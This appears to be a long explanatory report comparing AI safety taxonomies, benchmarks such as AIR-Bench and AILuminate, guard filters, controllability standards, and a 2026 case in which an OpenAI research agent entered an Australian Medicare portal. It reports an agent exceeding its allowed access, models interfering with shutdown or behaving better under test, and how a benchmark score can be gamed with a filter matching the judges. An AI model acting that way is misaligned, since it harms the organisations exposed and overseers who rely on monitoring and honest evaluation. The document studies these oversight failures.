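The 314 categories in AIR 2024 cover fewer kinds of behaviour than the number suggests. Sixty of them combine one of 20 protected characteristics, such as religion or age, with one of three kinds of discriminatory activity. Another 72 combine a type of privacy violation with a type of sensitive data. Together, these make up 42% of the total. If one more policy had listed a 21st protected characteristic, the taxonomy would have gained three categories but no new kind of behaviour.

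The fourth level is more useful where companies seem to agree. Most of them prohibit "celebrating suffering", a third-level category, but Cohere's guidelines mention belittling victims, Mistral's terms mention Holocaust denial, and DeepSeek and Baidu forbid whitewashing wars of aggression. Harassment appears in every company's policy, but no company covers more than six of the category's 11 fourth-level entries, which range from bullying to doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

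### What governments forbid and what only companies forbid

Zeng and colleagues compared the three jurisdictions at the third level.

| Where the risk appears | Categories |
|---|---|
| EU, US and China | Automated decision-making, unsafe autonomous operation, advice in heavily regulated industries, unfair market practices, misrepresentation, privacy violations, discrimination and others |
| China only | Disrupting social order; at the fourth level, damage to dignity and honour, and violations of image rights |
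| EU only | Exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation |
| US only | Displacing or disempowering workers |
| Company policies, with little detail in government rules | Promotion of self-harm |

The first row is uncertain because Zeng and colleagues count seven shared categories but name ten. The last row also needs qualifying because China's content risks include, in general terms, danger to physical or mental health.

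The EU and Chinese documents each mention 23 of the 45 third-level categories, but the EU's AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven. Many of the other categories in the EU documents appear in recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's purpose. The companies' policies together cover more categories than the governments' rules, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that governments could require more without adding to the burden on some companies.

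None of the companies' policies mentioned the disempowerment of workers. Only DeepSeek and Baidu explicitly covered fraudulent schemes, and only Stability AI covered non-consensual nudity, the harm at issue when xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Stability AI may have included that rule because it is an image company, and a text-only model is less likely to need it.

A longer list of prohibitions is not necessarily better. DeepSeek's policies had the broadest coverage, partly because the company served users in China, the EU and the US. Zeng and colleagues think some of the Chinese entries, such as "damaging state interests", amount to censorship. They also warn that a policy's coverage does not show how much a company does to reduce the risks.

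AIR 2024's sources have dated quickly. President Trump revoked the executive order, its only US government source, in January 2025, so no US rule among the sources now supports the entry on workers. OpenAI had already rewritten its usage policy while AIR 2024 was being written, and dropped the entries on depicting violence and on military use.

### AIR-Bench 2024

Zeng and colleagues built a test called AIR-Bench 2024 on the taxonomy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024*, an online record of the results, lists 7,723 test items, about 25 for each of the 314 categories. A judge model gives each reply a 1 if it is a refusal or a safe answer, a 0 if it does what the prompt asked, and a score in between if the case is unclear. The original study tested 22 models, and the leaderboard has since grown to 66.

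The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, uses the scores in its ratings of AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) compares eight models from that year:

| Model | Average | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
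| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba Cloud) | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

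DeepSeek had the most comprehensive policies in 2024, but its model ranked second to last, which supports the warning about coverage. The models differ most on system and operational risks. Part of that difference may come from prompts for professional advice, which some developers want their models to answer.

The averages match a simple mean of the four groups. The system group has 38 fourth-level categories and the legal group has 145, so each system category affects the average nearly four times as much as each legal category. The last column is more useful for a company that cares mostly about privacy.

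Like M3-SafetyBench, AIR-Bench has no harmless questions, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. A high score on a safety benchmark may therefore reflect how strictly a model refuses more than how careful it is.

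*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) credits AIR 2024 with making clear whose values define harm, since every category comes from a regulation or a policy. It mainly criticizes the test for using only single prompts to a model in isolation. The results do not show how a score of 0.74 relates to how often a deployed product will harm someone.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The AIMS Lab marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Newer tests are harder or cover more than refusals. *Toward a safer future*, published by Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026, introduced an index that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type. Its score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives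 more weight to refusing harmful requests. If those refusals counted double, for example, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, while one that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93.

Current safeguards sometimes fail under attack. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of a single attack getting past chemical weapons safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

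### AILuminate's 12 hazards

MLCommons developed AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singaporean government agency. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe the first full version. It has three groups of hazards:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
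| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Contextual | Sexual content; specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law |

The physical and non-physical hazards are meant as a minimum for every chatbot in every country. An operator can switch off the contextual ones, as a publisher of adult fiction might do for sexual content.

For most crimes, such as fraud, an answer may contain information about the crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Suppose a public library offers its members a chatbot that helps them write letters and stories. The chatbot may explain how investigators uncovered a famous swindle, or write a scene for a member's crime novel in which a character urges a friend to rob a bank. But its answer fails if it directly encourages the member to rob a bank.

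Some definitions are narrower than their names suggest. Defamation covers only statements that are verifiably false and likely to damage a living person's reputation. Hate covers attacks on sensitive personal characteristics but not on someone's profession or political affiliation. Evaluators accept specialised advice if it comes with a disclaimer, and they do not check whether it is correct. The library's chatbot would pass if it gave a member the wrong deadline for appealing against a fine but added "please consult a lawyer", and it would fail if it gave the right deadline without a disclaimer. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but the results are a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

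AILuminate's taxonomy leaves out much of what AIR 2024 includes, with no entry for political manipulation, automated decisions or harm to workers. It also omits bias, because each test consists of one prompt and one reply, and bias often emerges only over a longer conversation or many interactions.

### Grades that depend on a reference model

AILuminate has 24,000 English prompts. Developers can practise on half, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test so that nobody can train a model on the exact questions. Each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks openly for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and adds a misleading excuse, but none imitate an expert attacker.

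Several language models then judge whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small share of their decisions. Using several models matters because a single one might favour systems from its own developer.

MLCommons grades a model by comparing its share of violating answers with that of a reference. The reference combines the results of the two safest accessible models, meaning open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* sets out five grades. The last column shows what each would mean on the 12,000 official prompts if the reference gave violating answers to 2% of them, or 240.

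| Grade | Share of violating answers | Violating answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's share | 12 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times | More than 720 |

Only "Excellent" is an absolute standard. The other grades would change if MLCommons chose a safer reference, even if the tested model stayed the same. If the reference's share of violating answers fell from 2% to 0.5%, a model with 200 of them would drop from Good to Poor.

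A system can also earn a good relative grade and still fail often. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives the cut-offs between grades in the benchmark's draft jailbreak test as 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% violating answers. These figures imply that the reference gives violating answers about 15% of the time, so a system graded Good could fail on more than one prompt in five.

AILuminate's named English results cover 15 systems from 2024. None received the top grade of Excellent, and four received Very Good, including two Claude 3.5 models and Google's small Gemma 2. Eight received Good, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two received Fair and one received Poor.

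MLCommons tested two Mistral models, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B, with and without a filter on their output. Both were graded Fair without the filter and Good with it. The models had not changed, so the improvement came from the application layer. A buyer who knows only the name of a model therefore can't tell which grade applies to the product.

Results in other languages are more limited. MLCommons has published French grades for three systems, and only Mistral Large with a filter reached Very Good. Models from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia met the conditions for inclusion, but their providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. In a Chinese-language trial of 15 anonymous systems, MLCommons graded three Very Good, ten Good and two Fair.

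More recent results are less detailed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several frontier models were rated Good or Very Good under ordinary use, and that every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested across the whole AILuminate family, and describes work on tests for agents and for images.

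MLCommons has been fairly open about the weaknesses of its method. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the developers of an earlier version of the benchmark, released in 2024, listed the flaws that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on these flaws for version 1.0. MLCommons still warns that a good result shows only that the test found no critical weakness.

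### Filters built on the same categories

Hazard lists also help in running a service. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that reads a user's message or a chatbot's answer, labels it safe or unsafe, and names the category of any violation. Its third version uses hazards from the MLCommons taxonomy and adds abuse of tools that run code. IBM's Granite Guardian covers similar content and can also check whether an answer agrees with the documents a system retrieved.

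For the library, this kind of filter is much cheaper than training a safer model. The library can run it on every request and answer, choose which categories to block, and count how often each one occurs. But the filter covers only the categories in the taxonomy, so a category that the taxonomy omits, such as political manipulation, will not appear in the library's counts.

Using the same kind of model as filter and judge can also hide failures. Ghosh and colleagues considered Llama Guard and several similar models for AILuminate's jury, but they keep the final choice secret. A developer who knew which models were on the jury could use them as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system. Suppose the library's filter and the jury overlook the same 30 harmful answers in 1,000. The filter blocks all the other harmful answers, the jury finds no violations, and the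 published failure rate is zero instead of 3%.

### Three meanings of "misuse"

"Misuse" can mean a forbidden request, a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking request, or the harm that follows. The library's chatbot can illustrate all three.

A member asks the chatbot to write an anonymous letter threatening to hurt his neighbour. This is a **forbidden request** because the wording itself shows the violation. AILuminate would classify it under crimes, and AIR 2024 under harassment. The chatbot should refuse whether or not the member means to post the letter.

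Another member asks for help with the Spanish in a friendly letter to a widow he met online. The letter is about her garden and his late mother. He has a **harmful purpose**, which is to win her trust and then ask for money, but hundreds of honest members ask for the same kind of help. The letter itself does not fall under any category in either taxonomy.

Three months later the widow sends him 6,000 euros. This loss is the **resulting harm**, and it depends on much besides the chatbot, including whether her bank questions the payment. If the bank stops it, nobody loses any money, even though his request and purpose are the same.

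Each of the three can occur without the others:

| Case | Forbidden request | Harmful purpose | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for a threatening letter for chapter six | Possibly | No | No |
| The neighbour's enemy asks for one, and the chatbot refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
| The fraudster gets his letter, and the widow pays | No | Yes | Yes |
| A member follows wrong medical advice and falls ill | No | No | Yes |

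The last case is an accident, not misuse, but a count of injuries connected with chatbots would include it.

Prompt-based tests mainly measure how a model responds to forbidden requests. AILuminate simulates malicious or vulnerable users, but its evaluators can see a user's purpose only if the prompt reveals it. Ghosh and colleagues tell human reviewers to treat ambiguous cases as benign. That is the right rule for the Spanish letter, but it also means that the fraudster's request passes. They state that the taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". Artificial Analysis similarly limits its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out areas where context matters a lot.

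A stricter filter would not solve this. If 100 of every 100,000 letters that members bring to the chatbot are part of a fraud, a filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the honest letters would flag 90 fraudulent letters and 1,998 honest ones. About 96% of the flagged letters would be honest. To find the fraudster, the library would have to look for patterns across a whole account, such as the same affectionate letter to 40 different widows, which would raise privacy concerns.

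### What AI companies reported in 2025 and 2026

AI companies can see such patterns, and some publish what they find. Their reports describe selected cases, so they show which kinds of misuse occur but not how common each is.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, which are groups of accounts it believed were working together. The cases included scams, covert influence campaigns and cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded that most of these users were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster. It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it.

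Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described a criminal who used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded 500,000 dollars. Both taxonomies cover this case reasonably well. AILuminate lists hacking and threats as non-violent crimes, and AIR 2024 has entries for attacks on computer systems. But the categories describe harmful text, and Claude carried out parts of the operation itself, so a test that grades one written reply would miss most of what happened.

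In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. Many of the individual requests looked like ordinary security work, so the harmful purpose was visible only across the whole campaign.

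The August report also describes a case that the categories miss almost entirely. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities, and their wages went to a government under international sanctions. The false applications might count as fraud or misrepresentation. But once hired, the workers mostly asked for help with programming and workplace messages, as honest employees do, and no safety test would count a correct answer to such a request as a failure.

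Another gap appeared in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. The questions could be harmless, because the developers wanted the answers as training material. AILuminate's intellectual property hazard concerns the content of a single reply. Google's security map fits this case better because it has an entry for model reverse engineering.

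These figures can't be added up or compared, because one report counts networks, another victims or targets, and another accounts and exchanges. An increase from one year to the next could mean more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more. The reports also cover only services the companies run themselves. Zeng and colleagues point out that people mostly run open models on their own machines, where the developer has no platform for enforcing its policy. If the fraudster had used a model on his own laptop to write to the widow, no AI company would have had a record of it.

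## Controllability as a safety property

AIR 2024 and AILuminate mostly classify what users ask for and what a model writes back. Controllability is a separate property that concerns whether anyone can stop or redirect a system once it is running. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as the property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in how the system works. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT adopted it as one of their 13 safety attributes, alongside fairness and robustness.

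Controllability is unusual on that list because it depends on people as well as the system. The system must respond to instructions, and somebody must be able to give them in time. A bank can check whether a model treats men and women equally by running 10,000 loan applications through it overnight, but it can't test controllability without involving the people who would give the instructions. Controllability also helps only after something else has gone wrong, such as a mistake by the system or an attack on it.

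### Observing, changing and handing over

Suppose a vegetable farm lets an AI agent run its irrigation. The agent reads the weather forecast and the soil sensors, decides when to water, opens the valves and orders extra water from a canal company.

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) sets two conditions for controlling an automated AI system. The system must show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change its state. A state is a stage of operation, such as "watering field 3" or "all valves shut" in an irrigation system. ISO/IEC recommends that each state should be meaningful to the business, last long enough for people to test it, be visible to qualified staff through logs or similar means, and be reachable through defined operations.

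The farmer needs to know which valves are open, what the agent has ordered and what it will do next, but she does not have to understand the billions of numbers inside the model. ISO/IEC notes that controllability can be especially important where a technique cannot offer full explainability, as is usually the case with language models.

A control point is a part of the system's interface, such as a switch, where somebody can apply control. The span of control is the set of control points available for a particular purpose. If the farmer's phone app can close valves but can't cancel a water order, she can save her seedlings but may still receive a bill for 4,000 cubic metres of water.

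ISO/IEC treats handing over control as a separate process, in which one controller releases the control points and another takes them over. The handover changes nothing in the field until the new controller gives an instruction. The handover itself can also fail, for example if the day manager and the night manager each believe the other is in charge. ISO/IEC says it should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity.

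Time is usually the main limit on controllability. Suppose a stuck valve will drown the seedlings in field 3 after 20 minutes. The alert takes 2 minutes to reach the farmer, she takes 8 to read and understand it, and the valve takes 3 to close. That makes 13 minutes, so she saves the crop. At three in the morning, she needs 25 minutes to wake up and find her phone, so she loses the crop even though the software is the same.

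Intervening also has drawbacks, which ISO/IEC takes to include side effects as well as time and energy. If the only available command shuts every valve, and using it in a heatwave would kill the lettuces, the farmer will hesitate to use it. A command that shuts only the valves to one field would give her better control, even though it does less.

ISO/IEC defines an "out of control state" much more narrowly than everyday usage does, as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. The listed causes include broken communications, defects, resource shortages and security problems. The system does not have to resist anyone to be out of control. For example, an irrigation system is out of control if its radio link fails while the valves are open.

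The controller can also be a machine. ISO/IEC regards a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one providing the AI and the other the control. A timer that shuts each irrigation valve after 40 minutes would count as the control system. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an adopted ISO/IEC report on using AI where failures can injure people, lists a similar measure, a supervision function that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. The timer works at any hour, but it would also stop the watering after 40 minutes on a hot day when 60 would be right.

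### Reliable systems that nobody can stop

Alibaba Cloud and CAICT rightly list reliability and predictability separately from controllability. A clockwork irrigation valve that has opened at five every morning for ten years is reliable, but it is not controllable if it has no manual override. An agent that stops as soon as anyone tells it to is controllable, even if it is unreliable and waters the wrong field once a week.

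The farm could manage with one agent of the second kind. With 200 of them, it would face about 29 mistakes a day, and the farmer would be supervising software instead of growing vegetables. Controllability can make up for poor reliability only as long as people have enough attention to supervise the agents.

Being able to predict a system's behavior gives people time to act, but not the means to control it. Everyone on a farm may know that its AI agent floods the lower field whenever the forecast is wrong, and still have no way to prevent it.

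User misuse differs from both. Suppose a dismissed worker still has the app's password and opens every valve out of spite. The system has obeyed its instructions, but ISO/IEC defines a controller as an *authorised* human or other agent, so this is a failure of access control. Controllability therefore also adds risk, because an intruder can use every control point the farm adds for its own staff. Authorised users can have bad intentions too. A farmer who uses the agent to drain her neighbour's stream has full control of the agent.

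ISO/IEC reserves the word "autonomous" for a system that can change its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that merely works without human intervention under specified conditions is automated. An agent that irrigates a farm overnight by itself is therefore automated. It would become autonomous if it changed its own goal from growing lettuces to making money, and began selling the farm's water rights because that earned more. Many of the agents that companies sell as autonomous are probably only automated.

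### How car engineers rate controllability

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, uses controllability differently, as one of three factors that engineers rate to decide how strictly they must develop a component.

Engineers applying ISO 26262 begin with a hazardous event, such as a lane-centring system that steers towards oncoming traffic on a country road. As Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains, they rate its severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), the probability of being in that situation from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high), and its controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). A higher C number means *less* control. The controllability rating covers only control by the driver and excludes anything the car's electronics might do.

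The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D brings the strictest requirements. The level below A is QM (quality management), meaning ordinary good practice is enough. Adding the three numbers reproduces all 36 cells of the full grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

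For the lane-centring fault, a head-on collision has a severity rating of S3, and driving on such roads has an exposure rating of E4. Controllability thresholds are usually based on the share of drivers who could avoid the harm.

| Controllability | Drivers who could avoid harm | Sum | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |
| C2 | At least 90% | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
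| C1 | At least 99% | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |
| C0 | Practically all | – | None under ISO 26262 |

Suppose the steering motor in the first design is stronger than the driver's arms. Most drivers can't hold the car in its lane, so the fault is rated C3 and the electronics must meet level D. The engineers then limit the motor's force so that 95% of test drivers can correct the car, which lowers the rating to C2 and the required level to C. An earlier warning raises the share to 99.5%, which lowers them to C1 and level B. The collision would be just as deadly and the road just as common, but 5 of every 1,000 drivers who meet the fault would now fail to avoid harm, down from 50.

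The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has worked through this early stage of ISO 26262 for a generic automated lane-centring system. The method is stricter when a car has no driver, because the controllability rating is based only on what a driver can do. Such a car would logically be rated C3, so a fault rated S3 and E4 would require level D, however well the rest of the car works.

This approach has two advantages over a list of attributes. It rates events, so the same car can be easy to control in a car park and impossible to control on a motorway. It also requires engineers who remove the human to build better electronics. The grading schemes of TC260 and CAICT have no factor for controllability. TC260's "level of intelligence" captures some of it, since a more independent agent leaves less for people to decide. But two equally capable irrigation agents, one with a night watchman and one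 without, could easily receive the same grade.

An AI version would have to be strict about evidence, because developers would have a strong incentive to claim a better rating by naming an employee as the supervisor, even if that person couldn't react in time.

### Loss of control in the Chinese and EU texts

One of the five governing principles in version 3.0 of China's framework is "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". Under this principle, TC260 singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. All four are tasks for regulators and operators. Appendix 3 gives a short list of fundamental principles for trustworthiness. Pairing trustworthiness with control is consistent with ISO/IEC's description of controllability as a property that helps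 to establish trust.

In its entry on models whose behaviour departs from expectations, TC260 warns that such behaviour can defeat safety constraints and evade human intervention. It says this puts in doubt whether people can control a system's operation, whether they can interrupt it, and whether safety evaluations are valid. Being able to interrupt a system is a more modest requirement than being able to control it. The irrigation agent, for example, might stop on command but still be impossible to redirect, so that it returns to the wrong field each time the farmer restarts it.

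Experiments on whether models accept shutdown have found that some sometimes interfere with it. If a model can also recognise a test and behave better during it, a good result in such an experiment is weak evidence of how the model will behave in deployment.

In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that its speed and direction may go beyond what people can foresee and manage. Control points on individual systems would not help with this.

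The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

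"Modify" covers more than the farmer needs. She wants to close a valve, while the developer must be able to retrain the model and be confident that the change worked. Because the fault lies outside the model, the code also leaves out the farm's broken radio link, which ISO/IEC would count. The AI Act covers such cases separately, in its human oversight rules for high-risk systems, which require that the person in charge can interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

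### Model, system or organisation?

The three texts therefore place control at different points. The EU code treats loss of control as a model risk. TC260 lists refusal and evasion under model risks but addresses its principle to institutions. ISO/IEC treats controllability as a property of the AI system and deliberately excludes organisations. Its AI risk management standard uses "control" to mean an organisation's ability to restrict activities that create risk, but TS 8200 treats that as a separate meaning and does not use it.

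That is tidy, but a buyer needs to know about all three. Suppose the farm estimates the chance of each step when a valve sticks at night, given that the steps before it have succeeded:

- Somebody notices in time: 70%.
- That person gives the right instruction: 90%.
- The instruction reaches the agent and the valves: 98%.
- The agent obeys and does not reopen the valve to finish its task: 99%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 61% chance of saving the crop. A model that always obeyed would raise it only to 62%. Paying a night watchman, so that somebody notices 95% of the time, would raise it to 83% and is the cheapest way for this farm to improve its control.

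Controllability is not a property of the model, because on ISO/IEC's definition a system does not control itself. Training can at most give a model a tendency to accept correction, which somebody still has to provide. A developer would object that the model is a special case because it can interfere with the other steps. A broken radio link affects one number on the list, whereas a model that conceals what it is doing lowers the chance that anybody notices, and one that has copied itself to an outside server makes the valve switch irrelevant. Although this does not change where control comes from, it is a strong reason for regulators to examine highly capable models separately.

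Controllability is best understood as a property of the running system together with the people who operate it. A developer could publish how often its model obeys a stop command, but only a farm using the model can measure how long its own staff take to send one. The farm would have to repeat that test whenever it changed its night-shift staff.

Such tests also go out of date. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that when a model keeps learning in use, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. An agent that has adapted to a dry summer may respond differently to commands that worked in spring.

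### How often people step in

Most of these arrangements assume that a person who can intervene will do so. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study, based on usage records, of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is the work between one human message and the next. Anthropic attributes this to their switching from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent paused to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

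This is encouraging because it shows that many people don't leave the agent unattended. But an interruption rate doesn't measure whether they interrupted the right turns. Suppose 10 turns in 100 go wrong. Users who stop 5 of those, and also stop 4 good ones out of impatience, have an interruption rate of 9% and miss half of the mistakes. To measure controllability, the researchers would need to know which turns needed stopping. Coders are also a favourable case because they can read the agent's work and usually undo it.

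Asking for approval at every step is not obviously safer. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. A high rate is expected because most requests are presumably harmless, but a user who has just approved thirteen of them can easily miss that the fourteenth is different.

Research on automated driving better shows what people miss, because the experimenters decide when the danger appears. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. Drivers with nothing else to do took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Those who were reading took between 3 and 21 seconds and were generally slower. At that speed, a car covers about 800 metres in 26 seconds. A designer who allowed only for the average driver would give the slowest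 drivers too little time.

Besides the problem of speed, human supervisors may fail to intervene even when they are watching. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues reported an experiment in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The car then failed to react to an obstacle ahead, either a stationary car or a large bag. The drivers had been told to supervise the car, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road, but 21 of them (28%) still drove into the obstacle while looking at it. Many seem to have expected the car to deal with it, as it had dealt with everything else.

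At most 72% of these drivers avoided the obstacle, so the event would be rated C3 under ISO 26262, the same as a car with no driver. The half hour of faultless driving contributed to this. Better reliability can weaken controllability because people learn that they needn't intervene, and an irrigation agent that has made no mistakes since March will probably have the same effect on a farmer.

### The Medicare breach of June 2026

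In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and the company took weeks to find out. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. It reports that the agent retrieved public and non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after trying and failing to obtain non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything. Coker (2026),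 in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, adds that the government had no evidence of a wider compromise, though its investigation was still under way in September.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
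| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

The researchers' request was legitimate, so this was not user misuse. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent refused an order to stop. It may never have been out of control in ISO/IEC's narrow sense, because it might have obeyed at once if anyone had told it to stop. The case is therefore poor evidence about whether models resist shutdown.

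Two other kinds of control were plainly inadequate, the first being limits set in advance. Information Age reported that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A laboratory can have good reasons to run such agents, but then the restrictions around the agent, such as which outside sites it can reach, have to make up for the missing safeguards.

The other was observation, ISO/IEC's first condition. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A person checking one run a minute without stopping would need about 1,900 years to check a billion, so only automatic monitoring could have caught this one in time. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security told Coker that if one of the best-resourced laboratories can't see its agent doing this in real time, other organisations should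 assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring. TC260 had identified much the same combination in version 3.0, published ten days before the announcement. There, TC260 warns that an agent's faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations when isolation, real-time monitoring and constraints on the model are all insufficient.

Control then failed a third time, between organisations. Only Services Australia could repair its portal, and it didn't know about the weakness. OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting the breach, then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Under a similar deadline in Australia, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 17 August, more than three weeks before it did.

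Responsibility for the incident is easier to divide than the Australian government's word "rogue" suggests. OpenAI was responsible for the agent's limits, for monitoring it and for the late warning. Services Australia was responsible for the weakness in the portal and for how often it checked its inbox. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but its later cooperation constructive. It also faults the government's handling, finding that official procedures were designed for malicious attacks and that uncertainty about whether this was a new kind of incident delayed wider discussion of it.

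The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include considering mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), options for a "failure to prevent" offence.

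A reporting deadline would shorten the 29 days but not the 54 before them, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. If the deadline is counted only from discovery, the rule even gives companies a small reason not to look too closely. An offence of failing to prevent harm could correct this if courts treated a lack of monitoring as a failure in itself.

The published timeline of the night has too little detail to show exactly what OpenAI should fix. It does not establish whether a person or a program was monitoring the agent, whether an alert went off, what limits the researchers had set, or how the run ended. If an alert went off at five in the morning and nobody read it, OpenAI needs people on duty, but without an alert, more staff would have had nothing to respond to.

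## How the frameworks compare, and one incident sorted under each

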